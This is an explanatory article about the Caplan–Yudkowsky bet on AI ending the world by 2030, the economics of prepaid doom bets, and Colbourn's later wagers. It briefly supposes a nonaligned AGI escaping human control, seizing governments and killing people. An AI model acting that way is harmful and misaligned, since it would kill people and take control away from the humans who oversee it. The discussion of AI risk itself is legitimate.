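# The Caplan–Yudkowsky end-of-the-world bet and how to wager on AI doom

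## The 2017 bet and what its terms say

The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet is a wager on whether artificial intelligence will end the world before 2030. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 by PayPal to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned AI ends the world before midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030. He can spend the $100 in the meantime. In a prepaid doom bet like this one, the optimist, who expects humanity to survive to the settlement date, pays first, and the pessimist, who thinks extinction by then likely enough to take the money, repays a larger sum if people are still here.

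Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. It is nonaligned, in the bet's sense, if humans do not control it or it does not pursue what people value. The inflation adjustment ties the debt to US consumer prices, so the money Caplan gets back buys twice what his $100 bought in 2017.

Caplan introduces himself in *About the Blog* as a professor of economics at George Mason University and the author of books such as *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He bets in public on principle, and the forecasting site Metaculus quotes an oath he wrote for bettors that includes the promise "I will always put my money where my mouth is." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky has spent decades warning that an AI could soon surpass people and then kill everyone in pursuit of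 some strange goal. Aaronson's post is named after Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares.

Caplan and Yudkowsky had already argued about AI risk in March 2016, ten months before they made the bet. Caplan had asked people who lose sleep over one disaster why they worry so much less about others. Yudkowsky (2016) answered with a list of propositions about AI and asked which of them Caplan denied. One was that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine need not be kind. Another was that a machine can kill people without hating them, because it has other uses for their atoms. Caplan (2016) replied point by point. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", found some of the rest too full of jargon to judge, and remained doubtful.

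### The clauses

Caplan announced the bet on the economics site Econlib and printed the terms as Yudkowsky had drafted them, so "I" is Yudkowsky and "you" is Caplan. Yudkowsky called the terms a "semiformal understanding", and they read more like an email than a contract, but nearly every clause rules out a specific way the bet could go wrong.

The bet runs for thirteen years, so its terms allow for problems with the consumer price index. If the government retires or modifies the index, or if the figures go "totally bogus under the Trump administration", the two men choose another index or refer the question to a third party they both accept. Yudkowsky also wrote down the purpose, which is that Caplan should get back double his stake and no quirk of the index should make the sum ludicrously small or large. The precaution seems more reasonable now, because a lapse in government funding stopped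 US statisticians from collecting survey data for October 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) leaves that month's overall index blank. Yudkowsky did not list a missing month among the triggers, but if one were missing late in 2029, the stated purpose would be enough to settle the sum.

Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, called this the bet's central term. Without it, the two men could argue about how bad things have to get for the world to count as ended, and a pessimist could point to a ruined civilisation or a government run by machines and decline to pay. Yudkowsky set no minimum number of survivors and no standard of living for them, so on a plain reading a few hundred people in a reserve are enough for Caplan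 to win. Mark Bahner, commenting under the announcement, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by an AI would not count, and he thought Caplan was taking easy money.

Yudkowsky's own idea of the end of the world is different. He cares about what he calls the cosmic endowment, meaning all the resources of the reachable universe that humanity or its descendants could one day use. Under the bet, AI has ended the world only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface and, at the same time, an AGI outside human control is diverting the vast bulk of that endowment to things of little humane value. A third party decides ambiguous cases and must give the endowment the most weight.

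But Yudkowsky let the bodily test override the cosmic one. If people who are not uploads (minds running as software) are still walking around on Earth, Caplan has "unambiguously won", whatever is happening to the galaxies. Yudkowsky said he chose this rule because he thought it matched what Caplan predicts and cares about. Under this rule, a case can reach the third party only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so the judge would have to be an upload, an AI or someone living off the planet.

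Under another clause, Caplan wins if someone who controls an AGI wants to end the world in some specific way and uses the machine to do it, because the machine did what its owner wanted and the fault lay with the owner. Yudkowsky kept this exception narrow. Somebody who builds an AGI and turns it loose because that seems like a great idea has not made an aligned one, and Yudkowsky added that such an ending "would not surprise me". The clause doesn't cover a case in which someone controls an AGI and gives it an order that kills everyone, without meaning to kill anyone.

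The clause on simulations stops a pessimist from refusing to pay by claiming that the world ended without anyone noticing. The pessimist could otherwise argue that we live inside a computer simulation, as some philosophers say we may, or that a sufficiently capable AI had fooled people into thinking that nothing had happened. Yudkowsky specified that the world has not ended for the purposes of the bet if everybody still seems to be around and nobody definitely knows of anything "AGI-ish" having happened.

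An ordinary death does not cancel the debt either. If Caplan has died, the money goes to whoever has the best claim to be his heir. If Yudkowsky has died, his main heir takes over the debt, provided that heir inherited more than $200 of value from him. Yudkowsky indexed the debt to inflation but not the $200 threshold, so an heir who received $250 could already owe more than the whole inheritance.

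### Four endings

The wording gives these results for four states of the world on 1 January 2030:

| What has happened | Who wins | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control has killed everyone | Yudkowsky | He owes nothing |
| A pandemic has killed everyone | Caplan | Nobody is left to pay or collect |
| AI rules, and people are still alive on Earth | Caplan | Yudkowsky owes the inflation-adjusted $200 |
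| People survive only as uploads | Depends on the cosmic endowment | Yudkowsky may owe it |

In the pandemic case, Caplan is right but collects nothing. He wrote that he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases. The words "by nonaligned AI" therefore make almost no difference to who gets paid. The detailed clause also requires AGI to cause the diversion of the endowment, but not the deaths. Yudkowsky would win if a disease killed everyone and an uncontrolled AGI then took over the empty planet and the stars beyond it.

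AI rule is the most important exclusion for anyone who reads the bet as a measure of Yudkowsky's fears. If an AI seized every government, killed most of the population and permanently took the future out of human hands, but left some people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan the money. By his own standards, such a world might be nearly as bad as an empty one, because the cosmic endowment is lost either way. The bet covers only human extinction and leaves out many other catastrophes that people who worry about AI have in mind.

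The bet also covers only extinction by a particular date. David Condon, another commenter, thought that AI doom was plausible but that Caplan would win anyway, because AI was unlikely to become powerful enough before 2030. A reader called Luke proposed a film in which hostile AI appears just before the deadline and Caplan leads the last human resistance solely to hold out until New Year. This would work under the terms as written, because Yudkowsky would lose the bet if the last human died on 2 January 2030, one day after the deadline.

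The terms are hardest to apply if humans have become uploads. With no biological humans on Earth, half of Yudkowsky's condition is met, and the rest depends on who is in charge and what their goals are. If the uploads run their own affairs and spend the universe's resources on things that people value, AI has not ended the world, and Caplan or his upload can collect. If an uncontrolled AGI keeps a few uploads as curiosities and uses everything else for some worthless purpose, Yudkowsky wins. Most possibilities lie between these two, and the judge would decide them.

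### Why Yudkowsky made it

Yudkowsky's own account of the bet is stranger and much more modest than the short form suggests. One term required Caplan to tell readers that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to be destroyed and is trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end. Someone who read only the short form would probably conclude that Yudkowsky thought the world would end by 2030.

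Yudkowsky explained the joke in a comment under the announcement. If Caplan always wins his bets and Yudkowsky always loses his, then Yudkowsky should be the one to bet on doom. In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, would not win its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Both times he was on the same side as the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, people chosen for their records of accurate prediction. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning, and had just collected on three election bets (Caplan 2016), including one that Trump would not concede by the Saturday, which particularly impressed Yudkowsky.

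Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He did let readers infer that, when he "humorously" imagined what benefit he could get from Caplan's winning streak, his gut suggested that a world still standing in 2030 was about the most he could reasonably ask for. This is some evidence that he was pessimistic about the 2020s, but it doesn't give a probability. One commenter, Kevin Dick, took the idea of exploiting Caplan's streak more seriously. He guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's betting really does influence events, which would make the wager cheap insurance. Yudkowsky's word "humorously" counts against that reading.

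Caplan took the bet because he found the fear of AI doom fanciful, and he described the wager as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The bet is still open, with a little over three years to run. Caplan left the terms unchanged when he put the announcement on his newer blog, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

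The debt has grown with prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2017) put its index for all urban consumers at 242.839 in January 2017. The latest figure, for October 2026, is 337.511. If the bet fell due today, Yudkowsky would owe

$200 × 337.511 ÷ 242.839 ≈ $278.

The inflation adjustment has proved worthwhile, because a flat $200 would now buy only what about $144 bought when Caplan paid. Prices have risen by an average of about 3.4% a year since then, and at that pace the debt would reach roughly $309 by the end of 2029.

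Caplan's betting record, which Yudkowsky hoped to exploit, seems to be intact. The blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* gives Caplan's own count as 23 wins out of 23, and Metaculus calls the streak unbroken "for now". Forecasters expected it to have ended by now. On Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), the median estimate from 34 forecasters was January 2025, with a three-in-four chance of a loss by February 2026. Caplan does not appear to have announced one. His first loss is most likely to come from a bet on whether AI can do well on his exams by January 2029, since GPT-4 had already earned the top mark on one he graded in 2023 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). The streak also partly reflects how he picks his bets. As a reader told him after the 2016 election, a person who wins every bet has probably passed up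 many others he could have won.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have given a probability of doom by 2030 since he made the bet, but people with similar views have come closer to doing so. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Those ten years run to October 2036, so Soares could be right even if the world outlasts the bet's deadline by several years. A figure from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, fits that deadline much better. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction this decade above 10%, and agrees with a critic that the number seems to have no particular basis.

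Caplan still scoffs at the idea that AI could drive humanity extinct, and in 2026 he made the same bet again, this time with Greg Colbourn.

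## Why the optimist pays first, and how to set the price

In both of Caplan's bets, the optimist pays at the start, years before anyone can know who was right. An ordinary bet, in which the loser pays at the end, would not have worked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) wrote in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", because anyone who won that bet could never collect.

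To see what is wrong with the ordinary bet, suppose that an optimist and a pessimist bet $100 at even odds, and compare this with a prepaid bet that has the same net stakes:

| | Humanity survives | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | The pessimist pays $100 | The optimist owes $100 and nobody can collect it |
| Prepaid bet | The pessimist has had the use of $100 and pays back $200 | The pessimist had an extra $100 to spend before the end |

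In the ordinary bet, the pessimist can lose $100 but can't win any money he could spend, so he is Bostrom's fool. The optimist collects if he is right and never has to pay if he is wrong, because everyone will be dead.

Prepayment fixes this by giving the pessimist his money while he can still use it. He gets the $100 whether or not he is right, and if he is right, he never has to pay it back.

### Yudkowsky's first attempt

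Yudkowsky had thought about this problem in 2007, ten years before he bet with Caplan. He had come across another poll on when the Singularity would happen, meaning the point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. He thought the poll was worthless and wanted to replace it with a market. He proposed an "Apocalypse Bet" paid in gold. Suppose you think gold will become worthless in 2020 and I think it will keep its value until 2030. I pay you an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and if gold is still worth something after that, you pay me two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that the prices of many such contracts would show when people expected the apocalypse. He wanted the market to cover good outcomes too, since a friendly superintelligence might also make gold worthless.

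The economist Robin Hanson objected that bets like this only measure interest rates. In Yudkowsky's example, each ounce of gold is repaid with two ounces ten years later, a return of about 7.2% a year. Someone who expects no apocalypse might still take the early gold because he is impatient or can earn 8% elsewhere. Hanson pointed out that interest rates already mix people's preference for having things sooner with their beliefs about whether they will have to repay, and that the two are very hard to separate.

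Yudkowsky resisted at first because he thought traders who had the Singularity in mind might arrive at a different rate from the bond market. Hanson answered that nobody could make traders think about a particular topic, and that they would think about whatever helped them estimate the price. Yudkowsky later conceded in *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 online discussion, where he called Hanson's objection "a bit knockdown" and wished he had just said "Oops".

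A post by the economist Garett Jones on Econlib (2012) had prompted that discussion. Jones used the simpler design that Caplan later adopted, with one payment now and one repayment later. He called it an "uninsurance policy" because the seller collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that for $1 today, the pessimist should promise $2 in twelve years if he can put up collateral (property that guarantees the debt), and maybe $4 if he can't.

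Hanson's objection is about what other people can learn from the price of such a contract. Two people can still sign one and both be glad they did.

### What the pessimist needs

The repayment multiple, k, is the sum the pessimist owes if the world survives divided by the sum the optimist prepaid, adjusted for inflation. In the 2017 bet, k is 2. T is the number of years until settlement, and p is the pessimist's probability that doom comes before then. The pessimist discounts future money at a yearly rate d, assuming he survives to pay it. If d is 2%, owing $102 next year is as bad for him as owing $100 today.

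For every dollar he receives now, there is a probability of 1 − p that he will have to repay k dollars, which he values today at k ÷ (1 + d)^T. He gains from the bet if

1 > (1 − p) × k ÷ (1 + d)^T,

and therefore if

p > 1 − (1 + d)^T ÷ k.

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of doom above which the bet is good for him by his own lights. It depends heavily on d when the bet is long, and much less when it is short:

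| Pessimist's discount rate (d) | Break-even for Yudkowsky, 13 years | Break-even for Colbourn, 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about zero | 39% |

If Yudkowsky doesn't discount future money, he breaks even on the bet when the chance of doom is 50%. If he discounts it at about 5.5% a year, he could accept Caplan's terms even if he were certain that humanity would survive, because money growing at that rate doubles in thirteen years. For discount rates in between, the bet can be treated as a loan that charges him 5.5% a year. At a discount rate of 2%, he breaks even when the chance of doom is about 3.3% in each year, or 35% over the whole period.

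Greg Colbourn, who made the second bet in April 2026, received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date as Yudkowsky. He also repays double, but in less than four years, so he is paying about 21% a year in interest. Caplan called this a much better deal for himself than the first bet. He thought people who fear AI should like it better too, because AI has moved faster since 2017 than most of them expected. Both claims can be true if the pessimist's probability of doom has risen enough. At a 2% discount rate, the repayment would have to be about $416 instead of $500 to give Colbourn the same break-even probability as Yudkowsky.

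The formula treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is reasonable for $100 but not for someone's life savings, because repaying twice as much would hurt more than twice as much. It also leaves out the chance that the pessimist dies before repaying, even if the world survives. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal imagined an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years and doesn't care what happens to his heirs. He would take the money even if he thought the world was safe, so for him p has to include the chance of dying of ordinary causes.

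### A test on people who expected the end

You can't infer a bettor's probability of doom from a bet without knowing their discount rate, d, which is Hanson's objection in algebraic form. Someone who accepts Caplan's 2017 terms might put the probability of doom at 40% and discount at 2%, or put it at zero and discount at 6%.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, got around this by measuring impatience in a second group. The radio preacher Harold Camping had announced that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011, and that those left behind would suffer for five months before God destroyed the world. In the last couple of weeks before the date, the researchers asked 23 followers of Camping's Family Radio to choose between $5 immediately and various sums, up to $500, in four weeks. They gave the same choice to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a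 Judgment Day but do not claim to know when. Each person marked the later sums they preferred to the $5. The researchers then flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, they drew one of the sums at random.

The median Adventist wanted $7 to wait four weeks. Only one Family Radio member would accept less than $500. With k equal to 100 and the Adventists' 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 in place of (1 + d)^T, the break-even formula implies that the median Family Radio member thought the Rapture was at least 98.6% likely (1 − 1.4 ÷ 100).

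The researchers had to make the later payment, so no believer could default, and the Adventists' fairly ordinary answers suggest that people trusted the researchers to pay. The large multiple was also an advantage, because hardly anyone is impatient enough to turn down a hundredfold return in a month, while ordinary impatience can easily explain turning down a doubling over thirteen years.

### When the probability of doom drops out

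The optimist's side of the calculation explains why Caplan said he was mainly betting that real interest rates (the yearly return on money after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. He could have invested the $100 instead of paying it to Yudkowsky. If the world ends, he loses the money either way, so he only needs to compare the bet with the investment if humanity survives.

Let r be the real interest rate he can earn. Let q be the default risk, the chance that the pessimist doesn't pay even though humanity is still here. The optimist gains if

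(1 − q) × k > (1 + r)^T.

The condition doesn't depend on Caplan's own probability of doom. He could think doom was very likely and still do better by lending to Yudkowsky than by buying bonds. With k at 2, T at 13 and no risk of default, the condition holds as long as r is below about 5.5%, which is Caplan's figure. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that r depends partly on AI, because a serious prospect of AI killing everyone would push real interest rates up.

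Default risk matters much more to Caplan than doom. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, he would still profit on average with any q below about 35%. Ted Sanders, commenting under the announcement, thought the biggest factor in the bet's value was whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. Jones's two prices imply a worse risk, since going from $2 to $4 compensates the optimist for a one-in-two chance that he is never paid. But a pessimist who fully intends to pay must also pay the higher price. Over thirteen years at a 2% discount rate, raising the multiple from 2 to 4 raises his break-even probability of doom from 35% to 68%.

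The optimist's beliefs do matter if he would otherwise have spent the money, because he is then giving up something today for a repayment he may not live to receive. Suppose he puts doom at 1%, the pessimist puts it at 50%, and both discount at 2% a year. With no default risk, any repayment multiple between about 1.31 and 2.59 suits them both. The range is that wide only because they disagree about AI.

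The probability of doom can also stop mattering to the pessimist if he can borrow. Neither a bank nor Caplan can collect after the end of the world, so the pessimist only has to compare the cost of the two debts. Suppose the optimist earns 2% on his savings and the pessimist pays 10% on a loan, both after inflation. Over thirteen years, $1 grows to $1.29 at the first rate and $3.45 at the second. If the pessimist is sure to pay, any multiple between 1.29 and 3.45 leaves both of them better off because it cuts out the bank, even if they agree exactly about doom, and even if neither believes in it.

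### Is it just a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner made this objection in the first comment under Caplan's announcement, asking how the bet differed from any other loan and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He thought the bet was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to go on record, but that without the public debate "it's really just a loan". The writer Gwern had made a similar point under Jones's post in 2012, saying that long-term debt was probably a better way to bet on doom than a special insurance policy, because debt markets are big and liquid.

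In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, one participant quantified the objection with a loan calculator. Someone who borrowed $100 at 6% for thirteen years would owe $213.29, almost the same as Yudkowsky's $200. But the comparison leaves out the bet's inflation adjustment. If prices keep rising as fast as they have since 2017, Yudkowsky will owe about $309, equivalent to a loan at roughly 9% a year. If a bank had offered him a loan at 6%, he should have taken it instead of Caplan's bet.

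The same participant first thought a higher multiple would solve the problem, because if Yudkowsky had promised $400, the excess over a normal loan would measure his belief. Then the participant realized that a pessimist who gets worse terms from Caplan than from a bank will go to the bank. When asked, Caplan said he knew all this and that these were the best odds he could get.

The objection is right about the cash flows, so nobody can infer a probability from the multiple. But the bet still has advantages over a bank loan. It is a public prediction, and people will hold Yudkowsky to it in 2030 whatever he meant by it. Yudkowsky also said in 2007 that he would feel uncomfortable borrowing from a banker because he privately expected never to repay, and that he would want both sides to understand the reason for the loan. Another reader thought this was too scrupulous, since a bank that privately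 expected deflation would not warn its customers before selling them a fixed-rate mortgage.

A bank might also refuse the loan. Very few people can borrow without collateral and make no payments for thirteen years. Colbourn has said that he could not get a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, and that banks ignore your assets if you lack a steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency, but he also valued a wager for the signal it sends.

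If a loan is the better way to bet on doom, pessimists should be taking out loans. Caplan says he has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. Not saving for retirement is a milder version of the same thing, and Gioino reports that Nate Soares has added nothing to his retirement account in a decade. The LessWrong participant thought at one point that a refusal to bet "doesn't look good, on the margin" but is not devastating, and later doubted that one could learn even that much from it. The first view seems closer to the truth, provided that the terms are better than a bank would offer. Someone who claims to expect doom and turns down such a loan needs some other reason, such as the bother of a thirteen-year debt or having no use for the cash.

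### Money before the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave a reason of this second kind in *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020). He put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at around 50%, meaning a point after which it is too late to change how AI turns out, even if people are still alive. He wanted money to help prevent the disaster, so it was valuable to him only before that point. He concluded that a low-interest loan would be better for him than a bet at any odds, even if the other side paid up front.

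One reader suggested taking $100 now and returning $1,000 in 2035. Kokotajlo replied that he had already made such a bet, and that it was strictly worse than borrowing $100 and paying back something like $130. His figure implies an interest rate of under 2% a year, which is hard to get on a large sum. Another reader, Andy Jones, told him his real problem was leverage. Most lenders will lend only slightly more than the collateral is worth, because they can't distinguish a person with an urgent plan to save the world from any other gambler. Jones advised him to take the plan to charitable funders, who might accept a better world as repayment.

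The point of no return is a decisive argument against an ordinary bet, because the winnings would come too late to use. It is a much weaker argument against a prepaid bet, and in one respect it makes that bet more attractive. If the point has passed by the settlement date and people are still alive, Kokotajlo owes money he no longer has any use for. The p in his break-even formula is therefore the chance that the point of no return has passed, which is higher than the chance that everyone is dead. With p at 50% and a 2% discount rate, he would have gained in 2020 by taking $100 and promising anything up to about $244 in 2030. He prefers borrowing from a bank to betting, but this is the loan objection again, and it holds only if the bank is cheaper.

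A reader asked Kokotajlo whether he would still want to spend money on himself and the people he loved if the end came slowly. He said he would probably get by, since he was unlikely to have spent everything by then. He also said he didn't need money for his research, unless it was a great deal. He needed knowledge and capable people to work on what he thought was urgent, and he doubted he could buy either.

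So he tried to design a bet in labour, with the other side working first. In the follow-up post *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines*, he suggested that someone who expected AI to take longer might spend a share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and that he would then spend the same share of his on theirs for the rest of his life. He admitted that this was probably too much to ask. He also considered paying people now to promise that, if they came round to his view, they would publicly admit he had been right. But they would judge for themselves whether they had come round, and the promise would give them a reason to decide that they hadn't.

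## How to make repayment credible

Prepayment protects the pessimist but leaves the optimist at risk of not being repaid. The optimist hands over his money at the start, then waits years for repayment from someone who doubts that anyone will be left to collect it. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal wrote that a diehard believer would be "judgment proof", meaning that a court could rule against him but find nothing to take. Someone who expects the world to end on 1 April has no reason to keep assets for 2 April, and might give them to his church or spend them in Las Vegas. Bankruptcy would then free him from the debt, even if he later earned plenty.

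The reader thought collateral would defeat the purpose, because the pessimist would lose the use of money he was supposed to enjoy before the end. Suppose he receives $10,000 and owes $20,000 in a little under four years. If he locks away $20,000 at the start, he has $10,000 less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. If the locked account earns 5% a year after inflation, he needs to put in only about $16,700, but he is still $6,700 short. He comes out ahead only if the account more than doubles, and then the optimist would have done better to invest his $10,000 the same way. So if both can earn the same return, and the pessimist backs the whole debt with savings he would otherwise spend, no repayment multiple leaves them both better off.

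Simon Lermen restated the dilemma in 2026, in reply to challenges from Caplan and the economist Tyler Cowen. A pessimist who spends the money gives the optimist no reason to expect repayment, and one who saves enough to repay must leave double the original sum unspent until the end of the world. Lermen proposed betting on AI policy instead.

One of his readers suggested giving the pessimist an extra year to pay after the settlement date. He could then spend everything by that date and, if the world was still there, use the extra year to earn the money back. Another reader couldn't see how this differed from making the bet a year longer. The first replied that the bet would still settle on the original date and only the payment would come later. The objection is right about the cash, because the pessimist pays only if people are still around at the end of the extra year, as he would in a bet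 that ran a year longer.

But the suggestion does point to future wages, which the pessimist can pledge without giving up anything before the end. A participant in *Betting on bad futures* had said the same in 2012, while admitting that bankruptcy was a problem. Wages are good enough security for Yudkowsky's $200 but much less reassuring for a debt of tens of thousands, especially if AI has made it harder for people to earn a living. The reader who proposed the year's grace also raised that last problem.

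A house might also work as collateral. Someone in the 2012 discussion objected that a pessimist with collateral could sell it and skip the bet. The reply was that if the collateral is a house, the owner can take the loan and keep living there. This is better than selling only if the bet runs long enough. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, a similar one rents for $10,000 a year, and the owner can pledge the whole house in return for $100,000 now. Ignoring interest, if she sells and rents for four years, she has $160,000 left to spend, so selling is better. Over thirteen years, rent would leave her only $70,000, so pledging is better. A commenter on Econlib thought most people could skip the bet and run their wealth down to zero, though it might help someone who couldn't otherwise cash out the last 20% of a home's value.

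This assumes the pessimist is nearly certain of doom. Someone who thinks survival is about as likely as not will want to keep some savings anyway, and can pledge them without cutting what he planned to spend before the end. Greg Colbourn made this point when Yudkowsky told him he saw no financial gain in a bet if the pessimist has to lock up the repayment. Colbourn said he planned to hold about half his money for more than five years, because he put humanity's chance of lasting that long at about half.

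### Colbourn's bet with Vasco Grilo

By then Colbourn had made a much larger prepaid doom bet than Caplan's. Vasco Grilo announced it on 4 June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers (Grilo, 2024). Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think helping animals was a better use of money. He reasoned that a bet with someone very worried about AI would give him more to donate.

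Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028. If Grilo has died or can't choose, it goes to the last organisation he named, initially The Humane League, an animal charity. The repayment condition doesn't mention AI, so Colbourn would owe the money even if an AI had killed most of humanity but spared him.

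Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom if it arrived was about 90%. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year for the next decade. They disagreed less about the bet than these figures suggest, because Colbourn gave himself only about a 50% chance of not having to repay. Before interest, the bet was roughly fair by his estimate, because he would receive €10,000 and have an even chance of repaying €20,000. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little.

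The terms amount to about 21% a year after inflation, so Grilo could accept a large risk of default. He would otherwise have kept the money in a global share fund, and shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, each euro would have grown to 1.05^3.67 ≈ €1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet, while the bet returns €2 if Colbourn pays in full. Grilo therefore needed to receive only 1.20 ÷ 2 = 60% of the repayment to match the fund, and he expected about 90%.

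Colbourn thought that $10,000 would do much more for PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. He also wanted publicity, and would count it as a win if it persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by 2028 if the world survived.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the announcement, called it a bad bet for Colbourn, arguing that Colbourn could instead borrow $10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about $15,000 four years later. Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan, and he said that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed only about €16,700 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028, with no inflation adjustment, so Stein-Perlman was right that the bet was more expensive. In return for the higher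 price, Colbourn got publicity and an unsecured loan. Grilo, unlike a lender against cryptocurrency, can't sell Colbourn's coins if their price falls too far.

Stein-Perlman also thought that if Colbourn couldn't give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 in four years. Grilo had asked about this before he agreed. Colbourn rarely held much cash, but he guessed that, barring upheaval from AI, his net worth in 2027 would be between $500,000 and $100 million. He could afford to pay even at the bottom of that range, so the more serious risk is that he won't want to.

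A commenter called Sasha doubted that any real pessimist would repay. If you think the world is almost certainly doomed and that more money could help save it, Sasha argued, it seems crazy not to spend everything and deal with your damaged reputation if you survive. Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at maybe 60%, and that even at 90% he would reject that attitude, because people using up shared goods for short-term gain had created the danger.

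Grilo answered that the world would probably look about as risky in 2028 as in 2024, so Colbourn would be no more desperate. This seems the weakest part of Grilo's case. If AI gets even partway to what Colbourn predicted, he will be more frightened in January 2028 than when he signed, and €20,000 for PauseAI will look more valuable to him. A better reason to trust Colbourn is that he wants to make more of these bets, and nobody would prepay him again after a default.

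### What could stand behind the promise

Colbourn had willing opponents, but he said that guaranteeing repayment was proving difficult. For nearly a year before Grilo approached him, he had offered on X to take up to $250,000 and return double in five years, and had found one taker, for about $30. After Grilo's announcement, several readers also offered to bet against him, one of them for sums up to six figures. Colbourn would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to go faster, because he thought a bet against someone hostile to his views would send a stronger signal.

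His preferred guarantee was his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved, though he accepted that he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Other people have relied on reputation for large bets. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), five people staked $60,000 against $240,000 on whether the US economy would take off by the end of 2033. They used no escrow, and one of them, Andrew Ho, could owe $200,000. Reputation matters less in that bet because nobody pays until the result is known. If a loser defaults, the winner misses out on the winnings, whereas Grilo would also lose the €10,000 he has already paid.

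Colbourn also owned a house in Manchester that he let to visitors, so he could have pledged it without losing his home or the rent. He had heard secondhand that a lawyer thought a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Another commenter, Jason, suggested writing it as an ordinary loan secured by a mortgage, with the whole sum due in five years. The loan wouldn't need to mention doom, since nobody expects to perform a contract after human extinction. Jason warned that this might still break the rules on gambling, excessive interest or mortgage lending. In many places it is also hard to force the sale of someone's main home, and any earlier lender would be paid first. He advised consulting a lawyer in the relevant country.

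iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* compares the prepaid bet to a balloon loan, in which the borrower repays most or all of the money at the end. Because the lender gets little or nothing before then, most balloon loans are mortgages secured on land. Fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis, but some smaller lenders still do.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until settlement, removes most of the doubt about repayment but brings back the dilemma in full. Both sides also have to trust the third party for years. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds coins and releases them according to fixed rules, can replace the third party, but then both sides have to trust its code. Colbourn pointed out that he would also have to lock up far more than he owed, in case the price of the coins crashed. If the coins might lose half their value, he would have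 to lock up $40,000 to secure a $20,000 debt, in return for $10,000 now. He would get the surplus back only when the bet ended.

Colbourn thought paying the money as donations made trust easier. Grilo said the bet felt much like a large donation, which he was used to making and could explain to his family. He also trusted Colbourn more because Colbourn was acting for a cause. Paying through donations makes a default less painful for the optimist, but it doesn't strengthen his claim to repayment.

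### The conditional gift deed

In March 2025 Colbourn tried to make his promise more legally binding. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom* (bruce, 2025) describes the arrangement. The forum user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity bruce chooses, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each sum only if more than one billion biological humans are alive at the time.

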